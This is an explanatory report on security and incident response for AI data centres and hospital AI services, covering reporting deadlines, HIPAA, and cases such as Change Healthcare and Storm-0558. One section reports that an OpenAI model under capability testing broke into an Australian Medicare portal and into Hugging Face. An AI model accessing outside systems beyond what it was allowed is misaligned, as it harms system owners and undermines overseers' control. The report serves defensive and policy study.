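Keeping every detail of an attack secret would leave other facilities exposed to the same attack. The hash of a malicious file, a string of 64 characters, reveals nothing about the documents on the machine where staff found the file. A designated official should be able to approve the release of such details within hours. Staff can make approval easier by writing two reports from the start, a full one for the classified network and a short one intended for release.

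### Getting back into service

Recovery should begin with the management network and the firmware, since an intruder who still controls them can undo the rest of the recovery. This can be slow. Checking and reinstalling 1,250 servers in batches of ten, at an hour per batch, would take more than five days of continuous work. The Foundation advises operators to plan for long recovery times, though many will find these hard to accept while expensive accelerators are idle.

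The right checkpoint to restore is the latest one saved before the intrusion began, which may have been long before the first visible sign of it. If the intruder first logged in 40 days ago, according to the logs, a checkpoint from last week is not safe, even if it looks normal. If training data was poisoned, every checkpoint saved since the model was first trained on that data is suspect, so the operator has to restore an earlier one and retrain without the data.

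Stolen weights cannot be recovered, so the response to a theft is to limit what else the thief can do. The operator replaces every key and password that the intruder could have reached, and the developer assumes that somebody is now running the model without its usage limits or monitoring. If the model had memorised intelligence reports, the agency also has to warn the people whose identities it might reveal, which is much more urgent than restarting the cluster.

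### Who has to hear about it, and how soon

Several sets of rules may apply to one incident, and their clocks start at different moments. Laws on patient data have further deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | US defence contractors with sensitive unclassified information | Discovering a cyber incident | 72 hours | Binding through the contract |
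| 32 CFR Part 117 | Contractors with classified defence systems | A cyber incident on such a system | Immediately | Binding |
| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure organisations | Reasonably believing that a serious incident occurred; paying a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours | Not yet in force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
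| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovering a critical safety incident; an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days; 24 hours | Binding |
| EU NIS2 | Cloud and data centre companies, hospitals and others, mostly medium-sized or larger | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Binding through national laws |

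The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022 but has no effect until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law firm Wiley notes that the text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far it differs from the 2024 proposal (Wiley, 2026, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

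*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate that the proposed US reporting rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, including hospitals and 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors. These organisations would have to keep logs and other evidence of an incident for two years. CISA would gain subpoena power, and the incident reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require them to include incidents on systems that contractors run for them.

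CISA also introduced a more detailed reporting form in November, with questions about whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. An AI agent that acts on its own does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so whoever completes the form should explain the agent's role in plain words.

Whether a report is on time can depend on when the clock starts. In the example of the signing key, suppose staff find the suspicious login on Monday morning and confirm tampering on Thursday morning. Someone could argue that a defence contractor's 72 hours began on Monday and have just run out. Under CIRCIA's wording, the clock might start only on Thursday. Sending a short preliminary notice on Monday and correcting it later is safer than relying on a lawyer's reading of "discover".

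Under California's AI law, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the most capable model in the country, and the developer might not have to report it to California. NIS2 does not apply to public bodies whose work is defence or national security. A government buyer should therefore write a duty to report theft into the contract, with its own deadline.

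### What a deadline would have changed for Medicare

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not hear about the incident until September.

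Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, based mainly on Guardian reporting and OpenAI's own account. The model had found a way to make the server run instructions through a public reporting page without a password. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing its earlier training and testing. On 10 September, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Staff read it the next day, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber security agency) on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

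| Period | Length | Effect of a 72-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August: OpenAI had not noticed | About 58 days | None |
| Mid-August to 10 September: OpenAI was investigating | About 26 days | Cuts it to 3 days |
| 10 to 22 September: Services Australia had the email but had not contacted OpenAI | 12 days | None |

If OpenAI noticed on 15 August, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by 23 days, to 18 August. A 24-hour deadline would have brought it forward by 25 days, and California's 15-day deadline by 11. An earlier email matters because anyone else who finds a flaw like this can also run instructions on the government server. But more than half of the 96 days passed before OpenAI noticed, and every deadline in the table above for this kind of incident starts only when somebody knows about it.

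Those rules probably didn't require OpenAI to tell Services Australia either. CIRCIA and NIS2 place the duty on the organisation whose systems were affected. California's law is aimed at deaths, injuries and potential catastrophes, and its reports go to the state. Australia is considering powers to make companies quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers such as Medicare numbers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those powers probably wouldn't have applied either, since OpenAI found no sign that its model had reached records containing such identifiers.

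A better rule for this case would require a developer that has good reason to believe its agent has entered an outside system to notify the system's owner within 72 hours. It would also require the developer to search its agents' network records regularly. A weekly automated search might have found the access by 25 June, in which case the email would have been due by 28 June. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

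Organisations that receive incident notifications also need to prepare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays within the Australian government. A hospital network or ministry should publish a security contact that somebody monitors day and night, and the sender should telephone if nobody acknowledges the message within a few hours. SANS suggests checking whether the response plan covers a supplier's internal test that breaks into the organisation's systems, including whom to call and what to request.

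### Looking back through the logs

OpenAI found the Medicare access because of a different incident. Its models had got into Hugging Face, the code-sharing site, in July during a test of their hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about it on 24 July, unaware that a similar incident had already affected an Australian agency. OpenAI then reviewed its older records and found the events of 18 June. If it had kept those records for only 30 days, the review would have found nothing.

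After every serious incident or near-miss, once staff understand the method the intruder or agent used, they should turn it into an automatic query and run it over all their logs, at every site that uses the same equipment. They should then keep the query in the monitoring system and add a harmless imitation of the attack to the regular tests, so that the operator finds out if a later software update reopens the same hole.

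## Meeting the needs of hospitals and health data

Staff at a site that holds secret data can usually disconnect it while they search the logs, because an hour offline does less harm than a leak. For hospitals, the outage is often more harmful. If the operator of the forty-hospital service cuts every connection at the first alarm, the records stay private, but doctors in forty emergency departments lose a tool they may be using to decide whom to treat first.

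Operators of a secret site would not accept the risk that these connections create. Suppose there is a 2% chance per year that an intruder reaches the shared service through any given hospital's network. If these chances are independent, the chance of an intrusion through at least one of the forty hospitals is about 55% per year. The cap on how many records a ward can open should therefore also apply to each doctor's account, since an intruder may be using a real doctor's account.

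Security checks also take time that clinicians don't have. If 2,000 clinicians in a large hospital each unlock the system 40 times a shift, and a password plus a phone code takes 15 seconds, together they spend 333 hours a day logging in. Many would share accounts or leave screens unlocked. If they do the full login once per shift and then tap a badge, which takes two seconds, the total falls to about 52 hours. The system can still require the second factor before anything unusual, such as exporting a batch of records.

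### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It resembles an AI service in that many hospitals and pharmacies depend on a single remote supplier. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) calls the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare the most consequential cyberattack in the history of US healthcare.

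UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that on 12 February criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that let staff work remotely (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). The portal lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The intruders moved through the network, copied data, and on 21 February launched ransomware that encrypted Change's systems. The company did not know how they had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres, which stopped the attack from spreading but also shut down the service.

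Pharmacies recovered first, and by 7 March, 15 days after the ransomware attack, 99% of them could process claims again. On 1 May, 70 days after the attack, medical claims were near normal and payments were at about 86% of their earlier level. These are the company's own figures, and the pharmacy figure doesn't show whether patients received their medicine. In the meantime, pharmacists submitted claims by hand and some small practices struggled to pay their staff. UnitedHealth advanced more than $6.5 billion to care providers to keep them going.

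Witty also decided to pay the ransom. According to NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, the $22 million payment did not get the stolen data deleted, because the ransomware group kept the money and did not pay the partner who had carried out the attack. In July 2024, Change first reported the breach to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as affecting 500 people, the minimum for a public listing. A year later, according to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, the figure was about 192.7 million, more than half the US population.

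According to ArcaMax, UnitedHealth already required multi-factor login across the company, so checking compliance would have helped, but another written policy would not have. A weekly script could try to log in through every external login page with only a test account's password, and raise an alarm if any login succeeds.

Senator Ron Wyden argued that bigger companies should meet tougher security standards (Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*). Concentration does have advantages. Few hospitals could have rebuilt a data centre network in weeks with help from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as Change did. Suppose forty hospitals each ran their own AI service with a 5% yearly chance of a week-long outage. On average, two would lose service each year, usually at different times. A shared service with better security might have a 2% chance, lowering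 the average to 0.8 hospitals a year, but an outage would affect all forty at once, and no neighbouring hospital could take the overflow.

A shared service is therefore worth having only if the hospitals can leave it quickly. Change's customers switched to its competitors where they could. Hospitals that use an open-weight model can switch more easily because another supplier can run the same file. They still need a signed contract with that supplier and a test that its version gives the same answers.

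### Delayed blood tests in London

The Change Healthcare attack mostly illustrates financial damage. The best-documented case of harm to patients is the ransomware attack in early June 2024 on Synnovis, a company that analyses blood for hospitals and family doctors in London. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). By January 2025, officials had counted at least two cases of long-term or permanent damage to health, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm. The Independent reported that the total had reached 170 patients by June.

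King's College Hospital's trust found that several things contributed to one patient's death, including a long wait for a blood test result (BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*). Claims Journal (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had contributed to a death. This is a narrower claim than that the attack killed the patient, but it comes from an investigation of one person's care, which is stronger evidence than a statistical comparison of death rates. The harm count probably misses people, since a hospital can easily overlook a diagnosis that came a month late.

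Synnovis provided only one function, and the hospitals still had their doctors, beds and medicines. An AI service that only reads scans or summarises records could cause the same kind of delay if it failed after a hospital had arranged its staffing around it.

### What US law requires now

American hospitals must follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Security Rule, which HHS last revised in 2013, covers electronic health information that can identify a patient. The rule applies to insurers, most care providers and their "business associates", which are companies that create, receive, store or transmit such information for them. A business associate's subcontractor is also a business associate. If a hospital buys a summarising tool from a software company that rents accelerators from a cloud company, all three have duties under the rule.

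An operator that cannot read the data still has these duties. In guidance on cloud computing, HHS treats a company that stores only encrypted records, without the key, as a business associate, because encryption alone does not keep records intact or available (National Law Review). The same reasoning presumably applies to confidential computing. HHS does consider the nature of "no-view" services when it decides what each party must do, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR Offers Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*.

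On 9 September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission withdrew a policy that had extended its breach-notice rule to health apps and devices not covered by HIPAA, as the law firm Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* explains. A data centre could therefore have fewer federal duties when it holds information for a wellness app than when it holds much the same information for a hospital, although some states have their own laws.

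The Security Rule divides its detailed measures into "required" and "addressable". An organisation must carry out every required measure, such as analysing its risks. It must assess whether each addressable measure, such as encryption, is reasonable in its circumstances, and adopt those that are. If a measure isn't reasonable, the organisation must document why and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. A hospital can therefore comply without encryption, but only if it has justified that decision in writing.

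After a breach, a business associate must tell its customer without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. The hospital then has up to 60 days to tell the patients and, if the breach affects at least 500 people, HHS. If a cloud company supplies a software company that serves a hospital, these limits could add up to 180 days before a patient hears anything. The contract should instead give each supplier a day or two to report a breach.

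These notices are required only for "unsecured" information, so the theft of properly encrypted records generally does not trigger one if the thief has no key. That is a good reason to encrypt everything on disk, although disk encryption does not protect data in use.

### What HHS proposed in January 2025

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), still a proposal, would remove the distinction between required and addressable measures and replace many general duties with specific ones.

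| Subject | In force now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | Required, with exceptions for emergencies, some medical devices and patients who ask for unencrypted copies |
| Multi-factor login | No explicit requirement | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Recovery | A plan, with no time limit | Written procedures to restore critical systems and data within 72 hours |
| Testing the recovery plan | Addressable, at no set interval | At least every 12 months |
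| Checking a supplier | Written assurances from the supplier | An expert's written analysis as well, certified every 12 months |
| Supplier switches to its emergency plan | No specific notice | The supplier tells customers within 24 hours |
| Technical tests | No set interval | Scans for flaws every six months and a trial break-in every year |

The 24-hour notice would be the most useful change for a hospital that depends on a remote model. The supplier would only have to report that it had activated its plan, not why, so it could not wait until it had finished investigating. HHS leaves the form of the notice to the contract. Given the Medicare portal case, a telephone call to a staffed desk looks safer than an email.

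HHS argues that the proposal mostly spells out what organisations should already be doing. It points out that most software now has built-in encryption, and that its investigators keep finding hospitals and suppliers with no proper recovery plan. HHS estimates that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, and would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. Breaches affected about 42 million people in 2022.

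In December 2025, more than 100 provider organisations signed a letter urging HHS to drop the proposal (Fierce Healthcare's *More than 100 provider groups tell HHS to pull proposed HIPAA update*). In the text published by MGMA (2025), which represents medical practices, they object to the financial burden and "unreasonable implementation timelines". CHIME, the association of hospital IT executives, warns that the rule could threaten the financial stability of American healthcare.

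HHS's estimates give these critics some support. It expects the average organisation to need 1.5 hours to introduce multi-factor login and 4.5 hours to divide up its network. Some 1.8 million care providers, insurers and suppliers would bear $4.66 billion, about half of the first-year cost, or roughly $2,550 each. The rest falls on employers that sponsor health plans. That average may be reasonable for a dentist whose software already has these features, but a hospital group with thousands of old devices would spend far more. A new AI data centre is much better placed than either because it can include encryption and multi-factor login from the start, so its operator has little reason to wait for the law.

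The 72-hour limit is the most contested part of the proposal. The AHA at first wanted HHS to make the requirements voluntary rather than abandon them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*. By February 2026 it was asking HHS to withdraw the proposal, calling the limit infeasible and saying that parts of the proposal could increase risk (Awesome Capital, 2026). The AHA has a point, because Change needed 15 days to restore even its pharmacy service, and reinstalling the 1,250 servers in the previous section's example would take more than five days. An operator who hurries may also reconnect machines that the intruder still controls. But the proposal covers only critical systems, and an operator with a clean standby can switch to it and take as long as necessary to restore the rest. For some services 72 hours is far too long, and HHS asked whether certain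 organisations should have less time.

The EHR Association, which represents companies that make medical-records software, makes a narrower complaint in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that HHS wants encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A buyer can solve this by naming the NIST standard in the contract.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. The lawyers Higgins and Hafkey report in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) that HHS now projects July 2027 and classes the work as a "long-term action". The law firm Alston & Bird still considers a final rule likely in some form (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026), while another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, suspects that HHS will keep only the less controversial parts. Most organisations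 would have 240 days from publication to comply, so even on this schedule the new duties would not take effect until about March 2028. A facility that opens before then should still be designed to meet them, because adding encryption and a second site later costs more.

### How Europe and Britain differ

European and British privacy law is less specific about safeguards than American law but much stricter about reporting deadlines. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it, a hospital must normally report a breach to the privacy regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A data centre that processes records for the hospital must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. Losing access to records can count as a breach even if nobody has copied them. American rules require breach notices for improper access or disclosure, so an outage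 caused by a failed chiller would not require one.

The GDPR calls for encryption where appropriate (close to HIPAA's "addressable" standard) and for the ability to restore access "in a timely manner". It gives no specific recovery time, so a hospital in Paris or London must set its own in its contract. In England, suppliers with access to NHS patient data must also complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit every year. A company serving both Europe and the United States could adopt the shorter reporting deadline everywhere and add the measures that HHS has proposed.

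### Patient details in weights, prompts and logs

Fine-tuning a model on patient records can leave some of their details in its weights. HHS notes that generative AI tools have produced names and personal information from their training data. HHS treats identifiable health information in training data and prediction models as protected when a hospital or its supplier holds it for covered work. It says this in the 2025 proposal, but as an explanation of the existing rules.

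If a model has memorised patient records, the theft of its weights could be a breach of those records, and the hospital would have to decide whom to notify. HHS presumes a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Without evidence about what the model memorised, the hospital might have to write to everyone whose records were in the training data.

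A hospital group can gather some evidence in advance about whether a model has memorised patient records. For example, before fine-tuning a model on the records of two million patients, its engineers could add records for 1,000 invented patients with random details. After training, they would try to make the model complete those records from the first few words. If it completes none of them, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate for such records is below 0.3%. If the same limit applied to real patients, the model could still complete the records of up to 6,000 of them. The test also covers only the prompts that the engineers tried, and a model can more easily memorise a real patient whose details appear in dozens of documents than an invented patient who appears once. A good result is therefore reassuring but does not prove that the weights are safe to publish.

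The European Data Protection Board took a similar position in December 2024, advising that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could deliberately extract that data, or that it would appear in an ordinary answer, is insignificant.

Keeping patient details out of the model's weights is usually safer. With retrieval-augmented generation, the records stay in the hospital's database, which can control who sees them. Deleting or correcting a record is also easy in a database, whereas removing one patient from a set of weights may require retraining the model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for general skills, such as writing in the hospital's format, which engineers can often teach with de-identified records. But doctors' free-text notes are hard to de-identify completely, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify a patient without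 a name.

Prompts and answers need the same protection as the medical record. A question about whether two medicines are safe for a named patient is identifiable health information, and so are the copies stored in the gateway's log, the conversation cache and any monitoring tool. If the operator sends those logs to an outside security firm, that firm also becomes a business associate. HHS wants hospitals to examine how much patient data an AI tool reads, who receives that data and who sees the output. Listing every place where a prompt is stored is a good start.

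Security staff want to keep logs for years, but deleting them better protects privacy. The operator can split each log entry, keeping the record of who asked about which patient, and when, for several years, and deleting the text of the question and answer after perhaps 30 days unless an investigation needs it. Anything that influenced treatment should already be in the patient's medical record.

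### Planning for the loss of a remote model

When doctors rely on a remote model, the most dangerous failure may be one that nobody notices. For example, if a tool that marks scans showing signs of a stroke loses its connection, a radiologist may take an unmarked scan to mean the model found nothing. The software should label such scans "not analysed", and the hospital should test this by unplugging the connection.

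An update can also change a model's answers. The operator should keep each version fixed until clinicians have approved the next one, for instance after comparing both on 500 past cases. The standby site must run the approved version too, or doctors would get unfamiliar answers during an emergency.

Planners set two targets for each service. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable outage, and the recovery point objective is the longest period of recent work that may be lost. The following targets for the forty-hospital group are illustrative, and clinicians should set the real ones.

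| Function | Longest outage | Work that may be lost | What staff do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking urgent scans | 5 minutes | None: scanners resend them | Emergency doctors tell radiologists which scans to read first |
| Summaries in emergency departments | 15 minutes | 1 minute | Doctors read the records themselves |
| Letters for patients going home | 8 hours | 15 minutes | Doctors write short letters by hand |
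| Billing codes | 72 hours | 24 hours | Clerks hold the cases |
| Fine-tuning and research | 14 days | 24 hours | The work waits |

Targets like these also serve as the criticality analysis that HHS has proposed, in which an organisation ranks its systems in the order it would restore them. They are more useful than the yearly uptime figure that suppliers often advertise, because 99.9% uptime still allows nearly nine hours of outage a year, which could all happen in one night.

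Suppose the main site needs 120 accelerators at its busiest, of which the two urgent functions use 30. A second site with 40 can run those two functions with 10 accelerators to spare. At $3 an hour per accelerator, the second site costs about $1.05 million a year, compared with $3.15 million for a full duplicate. Its accelerators can work on billing codes and drop that work when the main site fails.

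The two sites should have separate power, network lines and administrators' accounts. If they share a login system, one stolen password could let ransomware into both. Copying new work to the second site every minute would limit losses to about 42 requests, assuming 60,000 requests a day. As with checkpoints, the group also needs older, disconnected copies. Intruders were inside Change's systems for nine days before the ransomware ran, so a week of backups would not have been enough. Keeping 90 days of backups would be safer.

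Paper is the last resort if both sites fail or the hospital loses its own network. Each ward could print its patients' medicines and allergies every four hours. Patients who have just arrived in the emergency department will not be on those lists, so the department also needs a laptop with a recent read-only copy of the records. The laptop should have its own battery and connect only to receive updates.

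Working without the model takes more staff. If a doctor needs two minutes to check an AI summary and 12 to read the full record, an emergency department with 240 patients a day needs an extra 40 hours of doctors' time a day, or five eight-hour shifts. The plan should state who will work those shifts and at what point the hospital postpones planned operations. Each department should practise working without the model for a few hours every quarter, because doctors who have used summaries for two years may have become slow at finding things in a long record.

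The outage ends when the wards are getting reliable answers again, which may be well after the servers restart. After an attack, forty hospital security teams will each have to decide whether it is safe to reconnect, and some may wait for days. The hospitals can shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on the evidence they will accept, such as an outside firm's confirmation that the operator has changed every password and reinstalled the software on the machines that connect to the hospitals. Staff then have to type their paper notes into the records before anyone asks the model for a summary, or the summary will leave out what happened during the outage.

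## Checking and enforcing the requirements

Every buyer first needs evidence of whether the operator has done what it promised, and then a way to compel an operator that falls short. Hospitals that agree in advance on the evidence they will accept before reconnecting have met the first need in that one case.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What happens | What it can show | What it can miss |
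|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | An assessor reads the security plan, policies and diagrams | Somebody is responsible for each requirement | Whether staff follow the policies |
| Independent assessment | Outsiders read records, interview staff and test some controls | The tested controls worked that week | Untested machines and later changes |
| Attack exercise | Hired attackers try to reach an agreed target | A way in that really works | Routes the team had no time or skill to try |
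| Continuous monitoring | Software checks settings every hour or day | When a setting changed | Anything nobody wrote a check for; false readings from a machine an intruder controls |
| Formal proof | Engineers prove that a design meets its specification | No input can break the proven property | A wrong specification, faulty hardware, and everything outside the proof |

An independent assessment is much stronger than a document review when the assessor tests the controls. Suppose the policy requires two people to approve any export of a checkpoint, and the head of training confirms that this happens. The assessor should then ask one of the approvers to try exporting a test file alone. The operator usually chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. A buyer can avoid this by choosing the assessor and fixing the fee before the work starts.

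Attack exercises can provide convincing evidence of weaknesses, but it is easy to read too much into a failed attack. A team of five working for six weeks puts in 30 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker, a leading state agency on a standard operation, has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, so the exercise involves about 0.6% of the effort the facility is supposed to withstand. The exercise is more informative if the team gets a head start, such as a working administrator's account, and tries to get a dummy checkpoint out of the building. The US military has its own red teams for this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that section 1507 of the act bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams without a certification to Congress.

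Formal proof suits small, stable parts, such as the program that checks questions before they reach the weights. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with under 10,000 lines of code. Its developers spent about 20 person-years on the system and the original proof, published in 2009. AI now writes many such proofs, so the effort required is falling quickly, but people still have to decide which property is worth proving.

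### The key Microsoft forgot to retire

In May and June 2023, the Chinese group Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people through Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. Federal agencies used the service, which the government had authorised after outside assessors examined it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, published its review in spring 2024.

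When a user logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a small file signed with a secret key, and the service admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. The intruders had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A separate flaw made the business email service accept tokens signed with that key, so the intruders could forge tokens and open other organisations' mailboxes without a password.

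Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier. It had been replacing these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a large outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. It had paid for a more expensive licence with better logs, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. By then the group had taken about 60,000 emails from that department alone. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It recommended that cloud companies include essential logs in the basic service, and that the government be able to re-examine an authorised service after a serious incident.

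An assessor reading documents could have found a sound policy on replacing keys, but a daily search for active keys more than a year old would have raised an alarm every day from 2017. An AI data centre has similar keys, including those used to sign checkpoints and release weights, and should run the same search. The buyer should also receive its own copy of the logs, since the operator may not notice a breach. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so nobody should count on a public review like this one after a breach at an AI data centre.

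### An official signs for the risk

A US agency may not run a system until a senior official grants an authorisation to operate. The official receives the security plan, an assessor's report, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and can then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. An official who approves the system formally accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. Authorisation therefore means only that a named person judged the disclosed risks acceptable, not that the system is secure. In the case of Microsoft's engineers in China, the security plan had left out an important risk.

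The intelligence fine-tuning site needs at least two approvals, because accrediting the room as a SCIF is separate from authorising the computers in it. The official responsible for each approval may assume that the other has checked the cables passing through the wall, so having both sign the same cable list would help.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one assessment of a cloud service, because repeating the whole process with every agency would be unworkable for cloud companies. In the traditional process, the company finds an agency willing to sponsor it, puts the chosen baseline in place, and hires a recognised outside assessor. The agency's official then decides whether the agency can use the service, FedRAMP reviews the package, and other agencies can rely on it. Under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate,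 but each still decides for itself whether to use the service. The company reports on flaws every month and has another assessment every year.

FedRAMP began testing a faster process, called 20x, in March 2025. Companies don't need a sponsor, and they supply much of the evidence in a form that software can check, so the checks can be repeated often. This would suit rules like the daily key search. FedRAMP started with systems rated low and moderate, and planned to add those rated high, the most relevant rating here, later. A buyer should ask which process a vendor used and which parts of the service it covered, because an authorised cloud may offer a new accelerator cluster that no assessor has examined.

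Congress also wants faster decisions. Section 1521 of the 2026 act requires deadlines for Pentagon officials who authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service. Deadlines can help prevent authorisation packages from waiting months for review, but they would be harmful if officials felt obliged to approve a package because they had run out of time.

### Contractors who grade themselves

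An agency authorises the systems it uses and those a contractor runs for it. Contractors also keep sensitive unclassified information on their own computers, which for an AI data centre might include drawings of its cooling plant. Defence contractors have had to follow SP 800-171, NIST's standard for such information, since 2017, but for years the government mostly accepted their own statements that they complied. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

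The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to fix this. Its first two levels mostly check whether contractors follow rules that already applied to them. Self-assessments began in November 2025, and phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended phase 2 and everything scheduled after it.

| Level | Who needs it | Requirements | Check planned | Check contracts may require during the suspension |
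|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors with non-public contract information | 15 basic measures | Yearly self-assessment | The same |
| 2 | Contractors with sensitive unclassified information | 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | An outside assessor for many, usually every three years | Self-assessment |
| 3 | Contractors on priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Additional measures from SP 800-172 | Government assessors | None at this level |

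The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain* (2026) explains that the duties to protect information and report incidents are unchanged. Contracting officers must remove the outside assessments from open tenders and, over time, from existing contracts. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name), keeps revision 2 of SP 800-171 as the minimum. The government can still inspect selected contractors itself.

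This affects the companies that design, build and maintain the facility. Until the suspension ends, the prime contractor may have no outside evidence about how a cooling supplier protects the plans. The approval that the defence cluster needs for its Secret documents does not change, because CMMC covers only unclassified information.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The Pentagon had estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at level 2 would cost about $102,000, of which only $31,000 would go to the assessor. The Small Business Administration puts the total at up to $594,000, according to CSIS. Much of the difference is the cost of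 new equipment and staff to meet the standard. Companies holding this information should already have paid for these, and are still required to while the assessment is suspended.

The shortage of assessors is a better reason for delay. In late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. If teams of three need three weeks for each contractor, they could complete about 3,400 assessments in a 48-week year. With certificates lasting three years, that would keep roughly 10,000 contractors certified, but the Pentagon expected tens of thousands to need certification. In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, urged the department to address external factors that could impede the programme. GAO had also warned that waiving the requirement whenever assessors were scarce would defeat its purpose.

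Neither problem justifies dropping outside assessment altogether. The Pentagon could have started with the few hundred contractors whose information would do the most damage if stolen, and added others as the number of assessors grew.

### A perfect score that was really minus 170

While outside assessments are suspended, a contractor that exaggerates its compliance mainly risks liability under the False Claims Act. Anyone who makes a false claim for government money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe up to three times the damage plus penalties. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

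LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company with two Navy contracts, gave itself the top score of 110 under SP 800-171 in October 2021. Government assessors visited in February 2024 and scored it at minus 170, where the lowest possible score is minus 203. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. That was about three-quarters of the value of the two contracts, which 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* reported as about $680,000. The settlement is not an admission of liability.

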